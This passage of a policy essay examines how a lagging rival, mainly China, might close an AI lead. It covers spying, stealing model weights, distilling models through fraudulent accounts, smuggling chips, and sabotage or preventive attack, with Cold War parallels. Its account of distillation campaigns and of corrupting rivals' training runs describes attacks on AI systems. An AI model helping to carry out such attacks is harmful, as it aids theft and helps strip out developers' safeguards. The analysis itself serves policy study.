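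The spying partly replaced research. Industries that received more secrets later applied for fewer patents, and the Stasi, the ministry that ran the spies, estimated that it had saved the country about 75 million marks in research spending. Patent counts may exaggerate the fall in research, because a factory cannot patent a machine it has copied. East Germany also relied more on its spies as Western trade embargoes tightened. Spying may have increased most in industries where East Germany expected to fall behind, but this result is not statistically significant.

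Stolen information was less useful where the productivity gap was wide. The same amount of it narrowed the gap about six times as much in the quarter of industries closest to West German levels as in the third-closest quarter, and it had no clear effect in the quarter furthest behind. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to engineers near the frontier being better able to use what they received. The spying example above therefore probably overstates the benefit of theft at large gaps. If a laggard 24 months behind could use only advances up to 12 months beyond its own level, a spying operation would gain it 3.6 months on average and be only slightly cheaper than research.

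East Germany fell further behind West Germany even in computers and electronics, the spies' main target. West German productivity in that sector was 376 percent higher in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without the spying, the 1989 figure would have been 562 percent. Across the economy, most of the benefit came from a few excellent items. The Stasi gave a rating of "very valuable" to less than 3 percent of the items it assessed. This suggests that for an AI company, guarding a few secrets very well may matter more than stopping every leak.

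### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so a thief gets the whole capability at once and needs much less expertise than an East German factory did. But the weights don't give the thief the training data, methods or experienced staff needed to build the next model, so the stolen copy soon falls behind.

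A model that could automate AI research would be an exception, because the thief could use it to develop the next model. The thief would still need computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries devoted the same share of that capacity to running a stolen model, China could run about one-seventh as many copies as the United States.

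Stolen know-how stays useful longer than a copied model, but using it takes more skill. The Cipher Brief describes the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose trial began in San Francisco in January 2026. He pleaded not guilty to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The secrets in the case concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Knowing them could help a rival train many generations of models if it had the engineers and factories to build similar systems.

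### Distillation

Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, so the copier doesn't need to break in. In a 2024 Chinese project, university researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation can transfer selected skills, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. It also works only on models the copier can query, so a project that kept its best models secret would be much less exposed.

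Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so the frontrunner's advance immediately gave the laggard a better model to copy. Anthropic also expects models built this way to lack its protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. If that is right, a laggard that distils will gain capability faster than safety, even if it never decides to cut corners.

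In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also said it greatly shortens development and makes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

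Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the list is poor evidence about how R1 caught up.

China disputes the accusation of theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. They have a point about distillation, since American companies also use it on their own models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers, in turn,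 now build products on open Chinese models. But downloading a model that its owner has published is different from using false accounts to get around a ban.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

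Both descriptions could fit the same facts. In the starting position of the second table, the laggard gets half its monthly progress from its own research and half from copying. Copying is then only one factor, but without it the gap would grow by six months a year indefinitely. A forecaster needs to know how fast Chinese companies would progress without American answers to train on, and nobody has measured that. The agencies have advised American companies to detect distillation campaigns, share intelligence about them and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. If this works, Chinese progress in 2027 will be an imperfect test of how much copying matters, because Washington also announced tighter chip restrictions in November, which could slow Chinese companies as well.

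### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips let a laggard do more of its own research but don't reveal how to build a model, so they add to its effort instead of replacing it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000. The annual estimate tripled between 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tighter American rules. This increase in smuggling resembles East Germany's response to the embargoes.

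Later evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. In trade data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced much smaller flows, including 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

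The largest criminal case concerns the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors announced charges against another defendant and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). In April, Epoch AI had counted Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, and together they made up most of its total for alleged smuggling. If the cases overlap, that total includes some chips twice.

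### One project or several

A national AGI project could make American models harder or easier for China to steal. Forethought argues that a single project would probably have better security than several companies, because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and face them before its defences were ready. A very large project could even be easier to infiltrate, since it would have more staff and buildings. The government could also improve security at several companies without merging them.

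Suppose that five American companies are each nine months ahead of China, and that each has a 20 percent chance per year of losing its best model to Chinese spies. The chance that China steals at least one model in a year is 67 percent, so theft shortens the American lead by about six months on average. A single project with a 24-month lead would lose just as much on average if its yearly chance of theft were 25 percent. To lose no more than the five companies do, it would have to be almost as hard to steal from as each of them, even though Chinese spies could concentrate on it.

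Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill to steal and the strongest motive. A merger would do nothing about smuggled chips. It would reduce distillation only if the project stopped outsiders from using its best models, which would also cut off American businesses.

### Whether a copier is still racing

A laggard that only copies can catch up with the frontrunner but cannot pass it. A government that only copied would have given up on leading, though it could still use AI in its factories and armed forces. If it also kept doing its own research, copying would make the race cheaper and give it a better starting point for trying to overtake the frontrunner.

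China shows signs of both racing and settling for second place. Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheap enough for use across manufacturing, which would suit a country content to follow. The university researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Chip smuggling looks more like racing, since buyers may pay up to twice the manufacturer's price, but factories also need chips to run copied models. It would help to know whether Chinese companies spend the money they save by copying on large training runs and untried methods, which would suggest that they still hope to lead, or use it to cut prices, which would suggest that they have settled for second place.

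Whether a laggard does its own research as well as copying matters most if the United States pauses. From the starting position in the second table, a laggard that does both would catch up about 14 months into the pause and then move ahead. One that only copies would halve the gap every 14 months and never overtake.

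## Sabotage and preventive attack by a rival that fears being shut out

A laggard that copies the frontrunner needs the frontrunner to keep working. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it. If China had that plan, attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating. But the plan would not work if the American project were secure against theft. If Chinese leaders could neither catch up nor copy, they might try to stop the Americans through sabotage or a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

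### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War destroys what both sides value, so in principle both should prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer to war. Fearon attributes preventive war to this commitment problem, not to a rival's growth in itself. A declining state could accept a stronger rival if it could trust that rival to keep to today's terms.

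*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why that trust fails. A state that will soon be much stronger has to promise its opponent future benefits to avoid a war now. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the state is "certain to want to renege" once it is strong. Its opponent foresees this and fights before the shift happens.

A simplified version of the argument fits an AI race. Suppose that everything in dispute between the two countries is worth 100. Let *S* be how much of it the laggard will lose once the frontrunner has AGI, *a* the chance that an attack prevents this, and *K* the cost of the attack to the laggard, including any retaliation. Before AGI arrives, the frontrunner can hand over concessions worth at most *g* a year for *T* years. If the laggard expects the frontrunner to break any promise after that, it attacks when

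*a* × *S* > *K* + *g* × *T*.

In the starting position below, *S* is 40, *a* is 50 percent, *K* is 10, *g* is 5 and *T* is one year.

| Case | Average loss prevented by attacking | Cost of attack plus concessions given up | Laggard's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | 20 | 15 | Attack |
| Shift takes four years | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Shift is half as large | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| Attack works 30% of the time | 12 | 15 | Wait |
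| Attack costs twice as much | 20 | 25 | Wait |
| Shift is twice as large, attack works 30% of the time | 24 | 15 | Attack |

Both sides would do better with a deal than with this attack. In the starting position, a package worth just over 10 would satisfy the laggard and leave the frontrunner with about 30 of the 40 it stood to gain. War would leave the frontrunner with 20 on average, minus its own losses. But the frontrunner can deliver only 5 in the year before AGI arrives, and the laggard has no way to enforce a promise of the rest.

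A wider American lead could change several of these quantities. It would probably increase *S*, for the same reason that it may raise enmity. A faster project would shorten *T*. But better AI might help the United States defend its data centres, which would lower *a*. The last row of the table is the worrying case, because a laggard that expects a very large loss will attack even when the attack will probably fail.

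Powell finds the same mechanism in bargaining over things that change future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Advanced chips are a modern example. A China that received enough of them would have less need to trust an American promise, because it would later be better able to enforce it. This is also why technology worked better than money in Stafford and Trager's model of a bargain with a laggard. But Washington would be giving away part of the lead that the project was meant to create.

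### The frontrunner may be the one that attacks

The most direct study of the danger is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper later published through RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables their analysis rests on: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable.

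The shift corresponds to *S* and *T* in the condition above, and the next two variables to *a* and *K*. The condition leaves out the last variable because it assumes that the frontrunner will certainly exploit its strength. If Chinese leaders thought this only 50 percent likely, the average loss that an attack prevents in the starting position would fall from 20 to 10, and they would wait. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands by a stronger rival as a form of conflict, so the United States could confirm China's fears by dictating terms, even without using force.

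Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. The frontrunner is the state with a monopoly to preserve, so their analysis implies that an American attack is more likely than the Chinese attack that many critics of a national project expect.

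A frontrunner that gets AGI has a reason to attack early, because its advantage will shrink as the laggard catches up. This is consistent with the standard models of Fearon and Powell, which, according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*, predict that a rising state will avoid war because it gains by letting its power grow. A frontrunner stops rising in this sense once it has AGI. It may also have new weapons that let it attack with fewer losses and a better chance of success. A laggard without AGI, by contrast, has a strong motive to attack but poor means.

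A frontrunner might attack for the sake of safety. In Gan's scenario, a careful winner had to stop the loser's project to avoid a catastrophe, and persuasion might not work. Chinese leaders can follow this reasoning too, and if they expect an American monopoly to lead to an attack on their laboratories, they will count that attack as part of the loss they face, which strengthens the case for acting earlier.

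The risk also depends on how quickly AI changes economies and armed forces. Burdette and Demelash find it highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the changes come fast and the first country to adopt AGI keeps its advantage. If AGI spreads slowly, a laggard has time to adjust. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that large economies and militaries would then take more than a few years to integrate it. Faster progress since then casts some doubt on the first assumption but not necessarily the second, because militaries with better models would still need physical forces such as navies.

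A shift can also be too fast to provoke an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that if AI took months to years to become overwhelmingly powerful, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough might take China by surprise. An intermediate speed is therefore the most dangerous, because the laggard can see the shift but the frontrunner has no time to compensate it.

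### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If a rival built superintelligence, other states would be in danger if it lost control of the system and at its mercy if it kept control. Either way, they would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, such as by corrupting its training runs or damaging its data centres.

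Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to foresee this and not try to dominate. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI. Their view is nearly the opposite of the discouragement claim, because they expect the laggard's threats to restrain the frontrunner.

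Mazarr, who also works at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM can answer that a saboteur only needs to delay an industry's most advanced project, not destroy the industry. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too subtle, limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of nuclear retaliation.

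Delaying the leader helps a laggard less when the gap is wide. An operation that stopped all American progress for three months would cut a nine-month gap by a third but a 24-month gap by only an eighth. As the gap grows, theft becomes more attractive and small acts of sabotage become less useful. A laggard facing a very wide lead would have to repeat small sabotage many times, risking discovery each time, or do something much larger. So a wide lead may discourage minor sabotage but still leave the laggard considering a major attack.

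Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which a rival's progress justifies an attack, and doubts that intelligence services could identify one reliably. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself in an accelerating cycle. This suggests a possible threshold that is more definite than "advanced AI", but the evidence would be inside a few companies' computers. A government might detect the self-improvement too late, or believe it was happening when it was not.

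The standoff is unstable as well as vague, because a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it may then be able to block an attack. Each side therefore has a reason to strike early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

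Mazarr's view of the technology weakens his warning somewhat. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If so, a government watching for such a moment would never see it, and nothing would set off the hair trigger. His warning is strongest if he is wrong about the technology or if leaders don't share his view of it.

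Sabotage may occur even if it deters nobody. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of mathematical games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. It also finds that adding the option of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition less stable. The games are solved mathematically rather than played by officials, so the results show what calculating governments would do under the assumed payoffs.

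An example (not Root's) shows how two countries can end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer that neither did. Each makes 12 months of progress in a year if left alone. Sabotage sets the rival back four months and leaves the saboteur worse off by the equivalent of one month of progress. Each country values its own progress, and values each month of lead as much as half a month of progress.

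| | Rival leaves it alone | Rival sabotages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country does nothing | 12 | 6 |
| Country sabotages | 13 | 7 |

Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, and both end up with 7 instead of 12. If they valued each month of lead at less than a quarter of a month of progress, neither would sabotage. American and Chinese leaders who describe AI as a race they must win tell each other that they value the lead highly.

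Root also extends the games to include dangers both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of powerful AI to others. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on preventing that spread. In the example, a joint project to protect both countries from terrorists would be worth more than a small lead.

### What would make an attack unattractive

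Mueller identifies three approaches to preventing an attack: defending the targets, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. The targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, computer viruses, explosives, bribery or assassination.

American AI is hard to destroy because it is spread among many companies and places. If an attack on a site had an 80 percent chance of success, an attacker would have the same chance of stopping a project that depended on one site. If any of five sites could carry on alone, and the attacks succeeded or failed independently, the chance of stopping the project would fall to 33 percent, and with ten sites it would fall to 11 percent. A national AGI project that pooled chips and researchers in one place would lose some of this protection, although a government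 could also pay for spare capacity that companies consider wasteful. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for the same reason.

Defence has an advantage over most military measures because a buried power line or a second data centre does not threaten anyone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a strategy on this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive the transition to AGI whoever reaches it first. Unlike a national project, the strategy does not aim to win the race.

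A wide lead makes it harder for the leader to deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage the laggard in return. Mueller compares a country that is losing the race to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If the United States and China each disabled the other's best data centre, the United States would lose more. It would therefore have to threaten something beyond China's AI industry, and China might doubt that the United States would escalate over a failed training run. The United States would also need to know who was responsible. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a corrupted training run might look like an ordinary fault.

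Positive incentives matter because a state decides whether to attack by comparing war with the alternative. Mueller gives the example of Japan's choice of war in 1941. He suggests reassuring a rival through technology exchange between American and Chinese companies, openness about American intentions, and benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. Continuing benefits help with the commitment problem if the frontrunner would still lose something by ending them after it has AGI, whereas breaking a guarantee of noninterference would not in itself cause it any loss.

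Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and he relies mainly on resilience. The commitment problem is worst for the frontrunner's promise, because Burdette and Demelash consider a country that has just gained an AGI monopoly the more likely attacker.

These approaches conflict in places. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable enough for sabotage to deter a bid for dominance, while almost everyone at RAND wants them protected. Openness reassures a rival but also helps it find targets. If the United States sabotaged Chinese laboratories to protect its lead, it would struggle to persuade Beijing that the lead was harmless.

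### The assumptions behind the race

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the fear of attack to argue against racing. Their 2024 paper *The Manhattan Trap*, which Rendall and colleagues cite, starts from two assumptions that advocates of a race usually make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. If both are true, a rival has every reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of concentrated power undermining liberal democracy.

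They allow that a country could race without a serious risk of war if its rival did not understand what superintelligence means, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival believed it could still win. But the discouragement claim requires China to understand the stakes, see the American lead and accept that it cannot catch up. The more the United States succeeds in discouraging China from racing, the more fully it removes these three protections against an attack.

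Advocates can reply that an American AGI might enrich the economy and improve the armed forces somewhat, which would justify a large investment without giving China enough reason to start a war to stop it. This is reasonable, but it weakens the promise of a decisive lead. If China expected only a modest American advantage, it would have little reason to attack, but also little reason to give up its own programme or accept terms from Washington. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works best against people who expect both total victory and a peaceful response.

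Like MAIM, Rendall and colleagues' argument depends on rivals recognising the threat in time. They expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence, which makes a preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over another's apparently harmless computing projects. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when it feared that the Soviet Union would gain a decisive advantage.

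An attack could also start with a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to become a war. Mueller notes that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had not caused the fighting.

### Nuclear weapons and mistaken beliefs

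Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not give anyone enough dominance to justify panic. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. To escape this threat, the owner of AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same time. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent each, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The defender could also add decoys. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner would be unsure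 of its chances.

Missile defence also cannot stop a nuclear weapon that arrives by other means. A country that feared an American shield could smuggle small devices into ports or hide them on the seabed. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

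If Fearon is right, a laggard with nuclear weapons has less to lose from an American AGI and more to lose from attacking. Suppose a nuclear war would be ten times as bad for China as losing everything in dispute, and an attack on American data centres would have a 2 percent chance of starting one. That risk adds 20 to China's expected loss from attacking, enough to make it wait in every case in the earlier table. Fearon's argument also undermines Aschenbrenner's hope that a large lead could neutralise a rival's nuclear forces, which weakens one source of pressure on China to accept a deal.

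OpenAI offers a reason to be less certain that hiding weapons will stay easier than finding them, as Fearon's argument assumes. In its hypothetical example, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, and navies would be operating submarines designed before those advances. Fearon would answer that the defender can also research countermeasures and move its weapons elsewhere. But a laggard with much weaker AI might not keep up, and the period before its countermeasures were ready would be dangerous.

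Mueller argues that the risk of war depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong, so he does not need to settle this dispute. A Chinese government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would miscalculate and might attack as a result. If it thought that an American AGI threatened the survival of the state, and considered that as bad as nuclear war, the loss in the example would be 1,000 instead of 40. An attack with an even chance of success would then be worth a considerable risk of escalation. Burdette and Demelash reach a generally reassuring conclusion but describe the same exception. They write that leaders might gamble on an attack if they expect to be at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and think they can prevent this without a general war.

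Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely. He does not deny that frightened governments make mistakes, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. His argument gives good reason to think that a deliberate war over AGI would be a mistake for China, but Mueller's is a reason to find that only partly comforting. Mueller's point is harder to use in a forecast, because the forecaster would need to know what a few people in Beijing think about a technology that experts disagree about.

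Both arguments still suggest that covert sabotage is more likely than an open attack. The nuclear deterrence Fearon describes works against invasion and large attacks, but it does much less to stop a rival from corrupting a training run. A leader who is only somewhat worried about AGI might also approve a cheap, deniable operation but reject a missile strike. A series of such operations could lead to a larger conflict that neither government planned.

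Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. Companies looking for investors have an incentive to oversell it, as do advocates who want to convince China that it has lost. The companies' claims also get more attention than the government's.

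## How states responded to large technological leads in the past

Governments have trailed far behind a rival before, in technologies they thought would affect their security or standing. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls nuclear weapons and the space race the two clearest historical examples of rivals reacting to each other's projects. The Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in the race for the atomic bomb and, by 1969, in the race to the Moon. It also seemed to be behind in 1983, when President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space.

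| Case | Gap | What Soviet leaders knew | What they stood to lose | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Four years | Spies' reports, then Hiroshima | Security and bargaining power | Ran a crash programme |
| Moon landing, 1969–74 | Five years or more | That Americans had landed | Prestige | Continued, then cancelled |
| SDI, 1983–91 | Unclear, as no system existed | American plans and their own experts' doubts | The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack | Began to match it, then chose countermeasures |

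### A lead that became urgent after Hiroshima

Soviet leaders knew about the Western bomb projects for years before they made much effort to catch up. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says a secret British report on building an atomic bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that his spies in Britain were passing on disinformation. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but in early 1945 it probably had no more than about a thousand people. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency to speed it up even when the United States was about to test its first bomb.

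Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and devastated the west of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin's order. The Manhattan Project had taken about three and a half years.

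The end of the war freed people and money, so Hiroshima was not the only reason for the change. But the hydrogen bomb followed a similar pattern. Soviet physicists recommended building one in the summer of 1949, and Beria, who was busy with the first atomic test, did nothing. President Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would build one, and Stalin signed the orders for a Soviet version within about four weeks, when the Americans still had only a plan. The Soviets reacted mildly when the Americans tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, because Soviet scientists did not know how powerful it was. If China behaved the same way, announcing a national AGI project could provoke a bigger response than years of quiet progress.

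The American lead in nuclear weapons affected the speed and size of the Soviet bomb project more than whether the Soviet Union would eventually have a bomb. Soviet physicists had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, and their government had a project before it had seen any American weapon. Mateusz therefore probably goes too far in arguing that the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima caused the Soviet Union to develop its arsenal.

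Stalin hurried to build an atomic bomb because he expected the Americans to use their monopoly to extract concessions, a fear that History Today's *Catching Fuchs* describes as nuclear blackmail. He did not expect an American attack soon, and thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away. Until he had a bomb, he took care not to look intimidated. Talks on international control of atomic energy began in June 1946 and failed. The four-year American monopoly did not make Stalin negotiate on American terms, which is what Aschenbrenner hopes an AGI lead would make China do. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs at first and never threatened to destroy the Soviet project.

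### How much spying and uranium controls mattered

The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described in detail from inside the Manhattan Project. Estimates of the time that spying saved are fairly close together:

- The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer that it was one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
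- The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts it at a year or two.
- The Federation of American Scientists gives about two years, "according to some estimates".

The estimates may agree only because people repeated the same guess. Flerov also had a reason to play down the spies, since their success took some credit from the scientists. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed more credit for the spies, and the scientists responded by publishing secret records of their own work. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it had left many questions for them to answer. If spying did save the Soviets one or two years, it shortened the American monopoly by a fifth to a third, since the monopoly would otherwise have lasted five or six years.

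The United States also tried to deny the Soviet Union a vital material, much as it now restricts advanced chips. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secretly secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, according to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. A Soviet team that went to Germany in May 1945 found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. But in August the Soviet Union still did not know where it would get enough uranium for the whole project, and it did not find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946. The shortage slowed the project significantly but could not stop it, because uranium was much more common than anyone had realised. Advanced chips differ from uranium because China has to learn to make them.

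American officials overestimated how long their lead would last. In October 1946, intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and the CIA acknowledges that this forecast hardly changed before the test. In September 1948, the agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Even Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, told Congress that another country would need 5 to 20 years.

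Gordin's explanation is that Groves judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, but Stalin made the circumstances abnormal. A forecaster can make the same mistake with AI by dividing the gap by China's present rate of progress to estimate when it will catch up. The forecaster would then be assuming that the laggard's effort will stay the same, which is the point in dispute.

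### Losing the race to the Moon

The Soviet Union was ahead in space when President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon, and its leaders did not take the promise seriously. They approved their own landing only on 3 August 1964, after news reports made clear that the Apollo programme was serious. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) uses the declassified decree to show how ambitious the Soviet plan was. The landing was due in 1967 or 1968, three or four years after approval, whereas Kennedy had allowed more than eight.

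In *Rockets and People*, Boris Chertok (2011), a deputy chief designer on the Soviet N-1 moon rocket, describes how hurry and a shortage of money affected the project. The N-1 could put about 95 tons into orbit, compared with more than 130 for the American rocket. To save weight, the designers planned to land one cosmonaut instead of two, left out some backup systems and allowed 15 to 20 seconds for choosing a landing spot, while the Americans had two minutes. They also had no stand on which to test the whole first stage, so they discovered its faults in flight. The second N-1 exploded on 3 July 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched.

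The Soviet Union may have cut these corners because it was behind, but a poor frontrunner might have done the same, since Chertok also says that the Soviet rocket industry could not afford American methods of testing. The Soviet Union also limited the risks it took. It repeatedly sent a spacecraft designed for cosmonauts around the Moon without anyone on board, but never considered it safe enough for a crew. By December 1969 most officials opposed a crewed flight around the Moon, which would have risked lives to repeat what the Americans had already done.

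The Soviet Moon programme continued after Apollo 11. At a meeting in December 1969, the minister in charge told the designers, "We do not want to retrace the Americans' path." Chertok proposed a more ambitious landing in 1975, with at least two cosmonauts, and a space station in the meantime. Officials liked the station because the Americans did not have one and the designers thought they could launch it within about 18 months. Many engineers left the Moon project to work on it. But Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Communist Party, promised that "we will have our revenge" and still demanded a Moon landing.

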